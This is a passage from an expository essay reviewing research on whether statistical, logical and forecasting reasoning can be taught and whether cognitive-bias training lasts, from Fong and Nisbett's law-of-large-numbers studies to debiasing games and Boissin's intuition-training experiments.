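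Weber and colleagues studied people's mistakes and found that many converted the counts they were given back into probabilities before calculating. The researchers link this to the Einstellung effect, in which people stick with a familiar way of solving a problem even though an easier one is available. If they are right, earlier schooling is part of the problem, because it teaches people to expect questions about chances to require probabilities.

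Counts also become awkward when there is more than one test. Suppose the woman has a second positive mammogram and the two tests err independently. Eighty per cent of 8 women is 6.4 women, so one has to start again with a larger imaginary group. Odds are easier here. Her odds of cancer start at 1 to 99, and each positive result multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is 80/9.6, or about 8.3. After one positive result they are 8.3 to 99, which is the 7.8 per cent found above. After two they are about 69 to 99, or 41 per cent. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) call natural frequencies the gold standard for a single test. They thought natural frequencies might suit a series of tests less well, so they compared the two notations in a randomised trial with 167 medical students and 162 psychology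 students.

### Small samples in everyday life

Everyday problems rarely come with all the necessary numbers, as the mammogram problem does, so people often need a rough sense of how far to trust the evidence. One helpful principle is the law of large numbers: the larger a random sample, the closer it is likely to be to the population it came from. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) tested whether people could learn to use this principle outside statistics.

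Their first experiment involved 347 adults and high-school students in New Jersey. One group read a four-page explanation of sampling and then watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn in which 70 per cent were blue. Samples of 25 came closer to 70 per cent than samples of four or one. A second group read three worked examples about everyday matters. A third group had both lessons, which took about 25 minutes. A fourth group read only a one-sentence definition of the law of large numbers and a brief example, and a control group had no lesson.

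Everyone then wrote answers to open questions. In one, a traveller called Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which is better. People answered well if they pointed out that Keith has tried each machine only a handful of times. Other questions were about athletes and cars, or matters of taste, such as which college a student would like better.

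| Group | Answers using a statistical idea | Of those, answers using it well | Good statistical answers, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% | 25% |
| Urn lesson | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Both | 64% | 71% | 46% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Twenty-five minutes of teaching doubled the share of good answers, while the definition alone had almost no effect. People evidently needed to see how the law worked or how to apply it.

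The worked examples all dealt with things that can be measured objectively, such as sporting performance, but they helped just as much with questions about slot machines or liking a college. In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, Fong and colleagues varied the subject of the examples, and again people did no better on the kind of problem they had practised than on the others. Trained people did sometimes overuse what they had learned. On three questions, about 16 per cent of them wrongly said a sample was too small, compared with about 10 per cent of untrained people.

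These tests came straight after the lesson. For *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning* (1991), Geoffrey Fong and Richard Nisbett taught people the law with examples from either sport or ability testing, then tested some immediately and others two weeks later. People tested immediately applied the law as well to the other subject as to the one used in their lesson. Those tested two weeks later did less well on the other subject, but still better than people who had had no lesson.

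### Four cards and a course in logic

Logic seems like it should be at least as useful as statistics. Much of the evidence on whether it is comes from the selection task, a puzzle Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on the front and a number on the back. The sides facing up show A, B, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on its front, it has an even number on its back?

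The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Turning over the 4 is tempting but unnecessary, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind an even number. Few people get this right, yet people have no trouble with a shop's rule that any receipt for more than $20 must have a signature on the back. They check the large receipts and the unsigned ones, which correspond to the A and the 7.

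One explanation is that people are more familiar with receipts than with vowels on cards. Cheng and Holyoak (1985), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*, proposed instead that people reason about permission using general rules, which they learn from experience and can apply to unfamiliar cases. They described a permission in the abstract: to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P. About 60 per cent of people solved this version and about 20 per cent solved Wason's, although action A is no more familiar than a vowel on a card.

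Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak and two colleagues then tested whether teaching would improve people's performance on the selection task. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) reports that, in the 1986 results, neither an intensive session on "if-then" rules nor a full university logic course helped. Brief instruction in how obligations work did, especially when the problem could be read as being about an obligation. A research grant summary on Grantome, a grant database, describes the benefit of teaching these everyday rules as lasting at least a week or two. Logic courses do make students moderately better at judging syllogisms, so the students were learning something, but they didn't apply it to the selection task.

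Lehman and colleagues studied how years of graduate study affect reasoning. They tested first-year and third-year graduate students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan, then retested the first-year students two years later. The questions covered statistics, conditional rules and confounded variables. For example, a link between taking Latin and scoring higher on a verbal test is confounded, because Latin may have helped the students or cleverer students may choose Latin.

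Studying psychology or medicine greatly improved students' reasoning about statistics and confounding. Law improved only their reasoning about conditionals, which psychology and medicine also improved. Chemistry improved none of the three. Students' choice of subject could explain a difference between lawyers and chemists at the end of a degree, but it less easily explains why the same students changed over two years, in ways that depended on what they studied. However, the psychology group had only 25 first-year students.

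### Why some rules are easier to teach

Lehman and colleagues think teaching works when it refines a rule that people already use in a rough form. Everyone has some idea that one bad meal is weak evidence about a restaurant, and everyone has dealt with permissions and promises. The "if" of formal logic is different, because it covers permissions, causes and arbitrary rules about cards, which people check in different ways. For example, someone who says that smoking causes cancer doesn't withdraw the claim after meeting a healthy smoker, even though in logic that one case refutes "if someone smokes, then they get cancer".

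This would explain why law students improved without a course in logic. Contracts often require one party to act if the other does something first. Medicine and psychology students study causes, including some that always produce their effect and others that only make it more likely.

Fong and colleagues' test may have been easier than Wason's selection task, because they gave credit for a vague mention of luck, while the selection task requires exactly the right two cards. But their stricter count of good answers rose as well, and the selection task was not obviously harder to begin with. Untrained people used statistical ideas on slightly more than 20 per cent of questions about matters of taste, close to the 20 per cent or so who solved the selection task. Fong and colleagues do warn that they chose problems which some untrained people could already answer statistically, and that a brief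 lesson may not help with problems that nobody can solve without training.

Whether a lesson carries over therefore depends on more than whether it is abstract or concrete. A lesson about an urn full of gumballs carried over to questions about colleges and restaurants, even though the urn has little to do with either. Similarly, people can learn the formula for Bayes' theorem and forget it within weeks, but they remember the version that relies on counting, which they have done since childhood.

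### Forecasting world events

Students in these studies answered questions whose answers the experimenters already knew. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, ran tournaments in which teams estimated the probability of future events, such as a leader losing office or a country leaving the euro, and waited to see what happened. One team, the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly chose some to receive training.

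The project scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities someone gave and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for any other. If a forecaster gives an event an 80 per cent chance, her score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28 if it does not. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect forecast and 2 for the worst possible. Always answering 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question earns 0.5. Forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe.

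The training taught people to begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases. To estimate whether a government will fall this year, a forecaster would first find out how often governments of that kind fall in a year, and then adjust for what is special about this one. The training also taught people to average estimates when they had several and to watch for common biases. Mellers and colleagues reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014) that the training improved both calibration and resolution over the first two years. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. She has good resolution if she gives clearly different probabilities to events that turn out differently.

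Welton Chang and colleagues followed the training over all four years in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016). By then it had a mnemonic, CHAMPS KNOW, in which C stood for comparison classes, P stood for post-mortems, and KNOW covered politics, such as knowing who holds power. The training took less than an hour. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11 per cent better than the control group's. Practice and cognitive ability also helped, largely independently of the training, as one would expect if mindware and processing capacity are separate.

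An improvement of 10 per cent is too small to notice on any one question. A forecaster who always gives a 55 per cent chance to the outcome that then occurs scores 0.405, where lower is better. If she gave those outcomes 57 per cent instead, her score would fall to 0.370, an improvement of about 9 per cent. But the training took an hour, and Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that its effect lasted through the whole tournament year. Forecasters kept making forecasts and seeing their scores during that year, which may be why they retained what they had learned when the people who learned Bayes' formula did not.

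### Bias, information and noise

A better Brier score does not show what the training changed. Suppose that, given the evidence available, half the events in a tournament have a 90 per cent chance of happening and the other half have a 50 per cent chance. Overall, 70 per cent happen. Four forecasters can expect the following scores.

| What the forecaster does | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Answers 70% every time | 0.42 |
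| Answers 90% every time | 0.50 |
| Answers 90% or 50% at random | 0.50 |
| Answers 90% for the likelier events and 50% for the others | 0.34 |

The forecaster who always answers 90 per cent is biased, because her answers are too high on average. The one who answers at random has no such bias, but her answers contain noise, which is variation unrelated to what will happen. These two forecasters score equally badly. The last forecaster gives the same two answers as the random one but scores much better, because the variation in her answers contains information about the events.

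Ville Satopää and colleagues built a statistical model to separate these three sources of error in the tournament data, and published it as *Bias, Information, Noise* in 2021. The model treats each forecast as a reading of an unseen signal about the event. Bias is the average distance by which forecasts are off in one direction, information is how closely they vary with the outcome, and noise is the variation left over. Reduced noise turned out to play a large part in the gain from training, as it did in the gains from teamwork and from grouping the best forecasters together. The division depends on the model's assumptions about how these signals are distributed. Even so, the result is surprising for a course that spent much of its time on biases. (Training people to recognise particular biases is a separate matter.)

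The training could have reduced noise by teaching forecasters to start from a reference class. Two people asked whether a coup will succeed may each start from the last news story they read, and the same person may start from a different story a week later. If they all start by looking up how often coups succeed, their answers will vary less for reasons unrelated to the coup. Averaging reduces noise only when there are several guesses, whereas this routine can reduce it in a forecaster's first guess.

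### Better reasoning, or better spotting of exam questions?

People who have just had a lesson on sampling can guess what the next questions are about. In their first experiment, Fong and colleagues even told the trained groups that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. These groups may have learned to recognise a type of exam question and still never think of sample sizes when choosing a restaurant.

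Recognising the type of problem is, however, a large part of reasoning well about it. In the same experiment, people used statistical ideas on 75 per cent of the questions that obviously involved chance, 48 per cent of those about measurable things and 33 per cent of those about taste. Once they thought of a statistical idea, they used it about equally well in all three. In another experiment, the team asked why a traveller who has a superb first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed when she goes back. Only 5 per cent of students with no statistics course mentioned chance. In a version where the traveller could not read the menu and chose by dropping a pencil on it, 50 per cent did. About 80 per cent of scientists with doctorates mentioned chance in the version without the pencil, although they differed from the students in more than their training.

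So the objection matters only if people need a classroom, or something like the pencil, to prompt them to reason statistically. Fong and colleagues tested this by telephone. They took 193 men enrolled in an introductory statistics course and called half in the first week of term and half in the last. They said the call was a survey of opinions on sport, and nobody suspected a connection with the course. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that winning the award takes an exceptional year, and the next is likely to be more ordinary.

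At the start of term 16 per cent gave an answer of this kind, and at the end 37 per cent did. The rise was similar on a question about batting averages early in the season, from 50 to 70 per cent. This is evidence that people use statistics without being told to, but after a term of statistics nearly two-thirds of the students still explained the rookie's decline by something like laziness. Fong and colleagues also had no comparison group of students taking other courses, who might have improved a little over the same months.

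The forecasting tournaments address a different part of the objection. No one could do well in them by recognising a textbook problem, and the training helped with questions about many countries and kinds of event. But forecasters had to give a probability for every question, so they never had to notice for themselves that probability was relevant. The tournaments did not test whether forecasters also used reference classes in everyday life, such as when estimating the cost of a new kitchen.

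After a term of statistics, students did no better on two other questions in the telephone survey. One asked whether the more talented of two squash players should prefer a tie-break of one point or of five. She should choose five because, by the law of large numbers, luck has less influence over a longer contest.

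## Recognising and correcting one's own biases

Noticing a fault in one's own judgement is harder than noticing that the law of large numbers applies to the squash question, because a biased judgement usually feels no different from a sound one. In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke broke the correction of a bias into steps. A person has to notice that something has influenced her judgement, want to undo the influence, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust for it.

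A correction requires all four steps. If someone manages each step 70 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, she completes all four only 24 per cent of the time.

### Where corrections fail

Suppose a teacher marks essays out of 100 with the pupils' names on them, and gives one charming pupil 5 marks more than his essay deserves. She may never notice, because her liking for the pupil feels like a liking for the essay. Anchoring, which Wilson, Houston and colleagues studied, is even harder to suspect. Merely considering an arbitrary number as a possible answer to a question affects the answer people give, yet few people would expect a number they know to be arbitrary to matter.

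Wanting to be fair does not correct a bias you haven't noticed. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, point out that biases affect even multibillion-dollar decisions, and that stronger incentives can make a bias worse if people don't know how they are biased. For example, a teacher who doesn't notice that a pupil's charm affects her marking might try to be fair by rereading his essay three times, and find more to admire.

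Say she does suspect herself of favouritism, and has in fact given him 5 marks too many. If she deducts 3, he still has 2 too many. If she deducts 12, he has 7 too few, a bigger error than the original 5. In general, if the bias is b and she deducts c, the remaining error is b − c, which is smaller in size than the original only if c lies between 0 and 2b. If she gets the direction wrong and adds marks, every mark she adds increases the error.

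She won't know b exactly, either. Suppose her guess at the bias is right on average but has a standard deviation of s, and she deducts a fraction k of it. The average squared error that remains is

(1 − k)²b² + k²s²

If b and s are both 5 marks, deducting nothing leaves an average squared error of 25. Deducting her whole guess also leaves 25, because it replaces the bias with an equal amount of noise. Deducting half of her guess leaves 12.5. Someone who is unsure how biased she is should therefore adjust by less than her best guess, and some corrections that look timid may be sensible.

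The last step is making the adjustment. The teacher can change a mark, but she can't read the essay as if she had never met the pupil. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) compare this with being unable to obey the instruction "Do not think of a pink elephant". They write that the brain, unlike a computer, cannot simply erase information it has taken in, so irrelevant information can keep affecting later judgements.

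Simply warning people about a bias has mixed effects. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's survey of experiments that drew people's attention to a possible influence. In some, awareness removed the influence entirely, and in others people adjusted too little. A warning helps people notice an influence, but they may still not know how large it is.

People can also adjust too much. Psychologists call it assimilation when something on a person's mind pulls her judgement towards it, and contrast when her judgement moves away from it. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) describe evidence of both. Petty and Wegener (1993) write in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* that earlier researchers had explained contrast as the result of people trying to correct for assimilation. On that account, a teacher who is afraid of favouritism may overcorrect and mark the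 charming pupil more harshly than the rest. But Petty and Wegener studied how people correct for contrast, which is possible only if contrast sometimes occurs before any correction, so a harsh mark does not prove that the teacher has overcorrected.

### The bias blind spot

Most people think they are less biased than their peers, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to people looking for bias in others' behaviour but using introspection to look for their own. Introspection reveals an intuition ("nuclear power plants feel unsafe") but not the process that produced it. The researchers also cite evidence that intelligent people have as large a blind spot as anyone else.

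Their own study covered more than half of the people who assess national risks, such as floods and terrorism, for the government of an unnamed European country. It received complete answers from 56 analysts and 116 master's students. Both groups rated themselves as less biased than the average person, by at least 0.9 points on a scale from −6 to 6.

The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students, meaning they were less inclined to look for evidence in favour of what they already thought. But within each group, how biased people thought they were had almost no correlation with how biased they were on the tests (less than 0.09 among the analysts and 0.03 among the students). A short training session reduced both confirmation bias and the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others, but the people who improved most on one were not the people who improved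 most on the other. Some of the tests were not very reliable, which would hide a modest correlation. Even so, accepting that one is probably biased reveals very little about where one's biases lie.

Training can improve self-monitoring in general. *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, a meta-analysis by Zhai, Yang and colleagues that has not yet been peer-reviewed, pooled 46 articles and found an average effect of 0.585 standard deviations (g). The effect was 0.627 on questionnaires and similar scales, where people largely describe their own thinking. It was only 0.327 on tests of whether people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones, a skill closer to what noticing a bias requires.

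### Considering the opposite

In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a method that does not require people to know how biased they are. They gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and one finding that it does not. People in this position tend to criticise the study they dislike and become more convinced of their original view. Asking one group to be as objective as possible did not prevent this. Another group did not become more extreme when they had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

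The request to be objective left people to find the influence and estimate its size themselves, whereas "consider the opposite" gave them a question to answer about the study. Someone who would have forgiven a small sample in a study she agreed with can see that it is a poor reason to dismiss this one. How far she changes her mind depends on what she finds, so she doesn't have to estimate her bias or even decide whether she has one. The teacher could ask what mark she would give the same essay if it came from a pupil who annoyed her, and leave the mark alone if the answer is the same.

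Korteling and colleagues report that the method has reduced various biases. But its success depends on how well a person can imagine the other case, and it can lead her away from a good answer, as it did some of Herzog and Hertwig's students. In experiments the researcher supplies the prompt, but the teacher marking her thirtieth essay of the evening has to think of the question herself.

### The average effect of training

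Training in biases is meant to get people to supply the prompt themselves. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered 54 randomised controlled trials with 10,941 participants. Its main analysis used 160 results from 41 studies to compare how often trained and untrained students committed biases. The average effect was g = 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

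If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.26 means that the average trained student does better than about 60 per cent of untrained students, compared with 50 per cent if training had no effect. The interval runs from 56 to 65 per cent. If half of untrained students give the biased answer to a question, about 40 per cent of trained students would still give it. A teacher would have to train ten students for one more to get that question right.

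Even this may be too generous. The reviewers rated every study as having an unclear or high "risk of bias", which here means weaknesses in how researchers ran or reported a trial. They also found some risk of publication bias, which inflates an average when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. They could not tell whether better scores on the targeted tasks led to better decisions outside the classroom.

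*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a commentary by members of the team, takes its title from Elon Musk's suggestion that everyone should learn about 50 biases when young. It reports that, in bias training, educational games worked better than lectures, and teaching several biases together worked better than teaching them one at a time. Training with good feedback reduced overconfidence. A University of Queensland news release (2025) suggests this is because people tend to remember only the occasions when they were right. But the commentary describes confirmation bias as "almost impossible to budge".

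### Can training reduce confirmation bias?

Several studies by an overlapping group of researchers suggest that training can help people recognise and correct their own biases. Morewedge and colleagues tested the detective game *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*. The player searches for a vanished neighbour and makes decisions that tend to bring out biases. After each level, experts explain the biases, and the player gets feedback on her decisions and practice questions. Other participants watched a 30-minute video about the same biases.

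The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behaviour by their character when their circumstances explain it better). The second used another game and video, which covered anchoring, projection (assuming that others think and feel as you do) and representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks). The table gives the average reduction in bias scores from their level before the training.

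| | Game, straight after | Game, at follow-up | Video, straight after | Video, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (follow-up after 8 weeks) | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment (follow-up after 12 weeks) | 32% | 24% | 26% | 19% |

In the first experiment, the game lowered confirmation bias by 1.09 standard deviations immediately and by 0.58 after eight weeks, while the video lowered it by 0.38 and then 0.26. Yet people who had just watched the video scored 69 out of 100 at recognising examples of each bias and telling the biases apart, against 59 for the players, so being able to name a bias evidently does little to prevent it.

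These figures compare people's results before and after training, and the experiments had no untrained group. People may do better on a second test simply because they have taken the first. Korteling and colleagues describe a study in which Rhodes and colleagues checked this by showing some participants a video unrelated to bias. Eight weeks later, these participants were also less biased, but they had improved less than people who had played the games.

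Practice of this kind could also explain some of Morewedge and colleagues' most encouraging results. The game taught people about three forms of confirmation bias, and they improved on three other forms as well. After eight weeks, they had improved by 0.65 standard deviations on the untaught forms and 0.24 on the taught ones. The lesson may have generalised, but familiarity with the tests would also have raised scores on the untaught forms.

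### The racing case

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) avoided repeated testing by using a single decision that students did not know was a test. Business students at HEC Paris signed up to play the first detective game at various times over 20 days. In one of their ordinary classes, they also had to solve a case about a motor-racing team, and nobody told them it was connected to the game.

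In the case, the student has to decide whether to race or withdraw, and the prizes make racing attractive unless the engine is likely to fail. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines have failed, and on its own it looks inconclusive. A second graph shows the temperatures at which they have not failed. Only someone who compares the two can see that failure is almost certain in that day's cold weather. (The case is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.)

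In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2 per cent of the 108 students who had not yet played the game made the wrong choice, which was to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of the 182 who had played it. The original article describes the trained students as 29 per cent less likely to choose wrongly, but the journal's current abstract gives the figure as 19 per cent. The lower figure is correct, since 58.8 divided by 72.2 is 0.81. The absolute difference is about 13 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 24.

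The result can be put on the same scale as the meta-analysis. Trained students' odds of racing were 0.549 times those of untrained students. Multiplying the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by √3/π gives an approximate effect size, which here is 0.33 in favour of training, with an interval from about 0.05 to 0.6. This estimate is close to the average of 0.26 for all biases, and the interval also includes effects too small to matter much. The study therefore conflicts with the commentary less than it seems to from the figure of 29 per cent.

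The students chose when to train, so the more careful ones might have signed up earlier. Those who had trained scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, though the training game could have caused that. Sellier and colleagues looked separately at 50 students who played the game within a day before or after the case. These students should have been more alike. Half of the trained students in this group chose to race, compared with 86 per cent of the untrained ones. This is some evidence against self-selection, but the group was very small.

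The students' written explanations are harder to interpret. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, against 2.07), but they did not give significantly more arguments against it, or pay more attention to temperature. If the game had taught them to look for evidence against racing, we would expect both to increase. They may just have become more cautious. Sellier and colleagues found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but that this did not explain why they chose differently. Even so, withdrawing is the right answer in this case, so anything that makes students more cautious will look like better reasoning. Giving them a second case in which the evidence favours racing would help to distinguish better reasoning from caution.

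### Comparing the evidence on confirmation bias

Heerma van Voss and colleagues used the racing case for training instead of testing. Their analysts and students had a 15-minute lecture on biases and then worked through the case as a group. They answered one set of questions before the training and a similar set right after it. Confirmation bias fell by similar amounts among the analysts and students. Half of each group took the two sets in the opposite order, so the improvement cannot be due to an easier second set, but it could be due to practice.

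| Study | People | Comparison | Measure of confirmation bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaryandini and colleagues | Students in randomised trials | Trained and untrained groups | Varied between trials | Hardly any change, according to the commentary |
| Morewedge and colleagues, first experiment | 243 adults in Pittsburgh | Same people before and after | Six kinds of test question | 0.58 standard deviations lower 8 weeks after the game |
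| Sellier and colleagues | 290 business students | Students who trained before or after the case | One decision in an unannounced case | 58.8% chose to race, against 72.2% |
| Heerma van Voss and colleagues | 56 risk analysts and 116 students | Same people before and after | Card puzzles and questions about testing causes | Lower in both groups straight after training |

The studies that found the clearest gains did not include an untrained group, which made their comparisons the weakest. Differences in teaching may explain some of the disagreement between the studies, since the game gave people far more practice and feedback than a lecture would.

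"Confirmation bias" also covers several different things. The game teaches people to solve Wason's four-card puzzle and to test whether honey improved a cake by baking one without honey. People may learn such rules for testing a hypothesis quite easily. Korteling and colleagues suspect that such training teaches a "trick" without changing the broader tendency to favour one's existing beliefs. The students in Paris had no personal attachment to the racing team, whereas Lord and colleagues' participants held strong views about capital punishment. There is reasonable evidence that people can learn to test a hypothesis better, but much less that training helps them judge evidence more fairly when it goes against something they care about.

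### Lasting effects and everyday decisions

Korteling and colleagues looked for studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, or that tested whether training affected realistic decisions of a kind it hadn't covered. They found only 12 that adequately tested people after two weeks or more. Eleven of these used games or videos, mostly about the same few biases. The games often still had an effect after 8 or 12 weeks, but no study followed people for a year.

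Only the study by Sellier and colleagues met the reviewers' standard for far transfer. The reviewers play down its result by saying that training carried over for only about 19 per cent of the students, but they misread the figure. If about 72 students in 100 would have raced without training and 59 did with it, the training changed the decisions of 13, or 19 per cent of those who would otherwise have chosen badly. The reviewers are still right that one non-randomised study of one decision is not enough to establish that debiasing training improves everyday choices.

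Longer training may do more to correct biases. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared a semester-long critical thinking class with other philosophy classes at the same university, with a total of 397 students. The critical thinking class taught five rules, including to ignore sunk costs (money, time or effort that nobody can recover) and not to infer a cause from a correlation alone.

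The teachers introduced each rule with an easy case, such as someone who decides that chocolate causes acne after eating a bar one day and getting spots the next. Once the students had agreed to the rule, they spent the rest of the semester practising on harder cases, mixed so that they had to work out which rule applied. A student might use the rule about causes for an exercise programme but forget it when discussing capital punishment. The teacher would then remind her of what she had agreed to in the easy case.

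By the end, students in the class were less biased than the other students by more than 0.8 standard deviations on four of the five rules, and the difference lasted at least 16 months. An effect of 0.8 would put the average student in the class ahead of about 79 per cent of the others. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Bishop and colleagues designed the study to check whether students had merely become more sceptical, a worry the racing case also raises. However, students had chosen their own classes, so those who took critical thinking may have been readier to learn it.

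The class gave students months of practice at noticing when a rule applies, which a one-hour game cannot provide. Students also did not have to estimate a bias, because each rule forbids a particular kind of reasoning. Someone deciding whether to leave a failing relationship can notice that she is counting the years she has put into it, and stop counting them. The teacher with the charming pupil cannot do the same, because his charm was never one of her stated reasons for the mark. Bishop and colleagues say they chose biases that come from following a poor rule rather than from associations such as stereotypes. We can therefore learn little from their results about the second kind, where a correction may require changing the first impression itself.

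### Using biases against other people's arguments

In a 2007 essay, *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, Yudkowsky warned that people who learn about biases may look for them only in arguments they dislike. Someone who does this doesn't test arguments for what she already believes, so her acceptance rates a and b in the earlier formula for checking are both 1 for those beliefs. As she learns to find more faults, she can dismiss everything else more easily.

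There is some evidence that knowledge can strengthen bias. In a 2006 study, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge had people read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. People argued against the ones they disagreed with, accepted the others uncritically, and came away with stronger views. Those who knew most about politics polarised the most. But the study measured knowledge of politics, not knowledge of biases, and people who follow politics closely may also care more about winning the argument.

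Trials of debiasing training offer indirect, mostly reassuring evidence on whether learning about biases makes people see them only in others. If it did, their bias blind spot should grow. In Morewedge and colleagues' first experiment, the blind spot was 0.89 standard deviations smaller than before training eight weeks after the game, and 0.49 smaller eight weeks after the video. Sellier and colleagues' trained students also had a smaller blind spot than the untrained ones. Korteling and colleagues describe one study in which a training video slightly increased both the blind spot and confirmation bias, but the increases could easily be due to chance.

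However, a smaller blind spot may not mean fairer reasoning. People rate how biased they are compared with others on the scale, and anyone who has just been taught about the blind spot knows how to give a modest answer. A better test would be to train people and then give them Lord and colleagues' two studies of capital punishment. Training has improved their judgement if it makes them more critical of both studies, but it has left them worse off if it only helps them find more faults in the study they disagree with.

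## Whether training really leaves the machinery unchanged

The students in Bishop and colleagues' critical thinking class were still less biased 16 months later, so the class must have changed something in their brains. It may only have added knowledge, such as a rule about sunk costs that they could recall when they had time to think. The rule might also have become automatic, so that they no longer felt tempted by sunk costs. Or the class might have improved a general capacity such as working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it.

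A test that gives people plenty of time cannot distinguish between these changes, because any of them could lead to the right answer. If a response has become automatic, people should give it even when they have no time to think. If a general capacity has improved, they should also do better on unrelated tasks that depend on it.

### Training the first answer

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

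In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) tested whether training could change the quick, intuitive answer of 10 cents. On a common view, slower deliberation has to overrule that answer, so training would work by making people better at overruling it.

They asked people to answer each problem twice. For the first answer, people had eight seconds and had to remember a pattern of four crosses in a grid. (Without a time limit, people who solve the bat-and-ball problem usually take more than 30 seconds.) People then saw the same problem and could take as long as they liked. The researchers discarded trials in which someone missed the deadline or forgot the pattern.

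Between two rounds of such problems, half the participants read short explanations of three examples. Each explanation gave the tempting answer, showed without algebra that its prices did not add up, and then showed that the right answer's prices did. The other participants solved the same examples with no explanation. The training took less than five minutes.

In their second study, which analysed data from 90 people, the trained group's first answers rose from 8 to 54 per cent correct. After training, people got both their first and second answers right on 52 per cent of the problems, and corrected a wrong first answer on only 10 per cent. Most of those who could now solve the problem no longer had a wrong intuition to overrule.

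The bat-and-ball problem is unusual, though, because the tempting answer is arithmetic that nobody cares about. In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with problems in which a stereotype suggests the wrong answer. In one, a group contains 996 businessmen and 4 firemen, and a randomly chosen member is brave. Many people guess that he is a fireman, but he is more likely to be a businessman as long as more than four of the businessmen are brave. In another, Emery has studied robotics and likes AI. People tend to think he is more likely to be "a cashier and a computer hacker" than "a cashier", although everyone who is both is a cashier.

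In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024) then gave all three kinds of problem to 147 French speakers. The table shows the percentage of first answers that were right.

| Problems | Time limit | Trained, before | Trained, after | Untrained, before | Untrained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 8 seconds | 8.3 | 54.0 | 5.2 | 11.3 |
| Businessmen and firemen | 3 seconds | 27.0 | 75.3 | 39.6 | 45.8 |
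| Cashier and hacker | 5 seconds | 15.9 | 60.3 | 15.4 | 17.9 |
| All three, in French | 3 to 8 seconds | 37.8 | 82.8 | 32.8 | 39.2 |

Nearly two-thirds of the French participants had seen the bat-and-ball problem before, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The researchers also included problems whose tempting answer was correct, and both groups got about 90 per cent of these right. So the training had not simply taught people to reject whatever came to mind.

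### How far the new intuitions reach

Someone could solve every bat-and-ball problem by halving the answer that comes to mind, without understanding why that works. To check for this, Boissin and colleagues added a second ball. A bat and two balls cost $2.60, and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls together. How much does one ball cost? The tempting answer is 60 cents, and halving it gives 30, but the right answer is 15.

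On this version, which has one more ball, the trained group's correct first answers rose from 6 to 28 per cent, while the untrained group's rose from 6 to 13 per cent. People who had improved on the ordinary version gave fewer halved answers after training, which suggests that they had understood the problem. But the trained group's gain was only half as large as on the ordinary version, and it was still much smaller when people had unlimited time.

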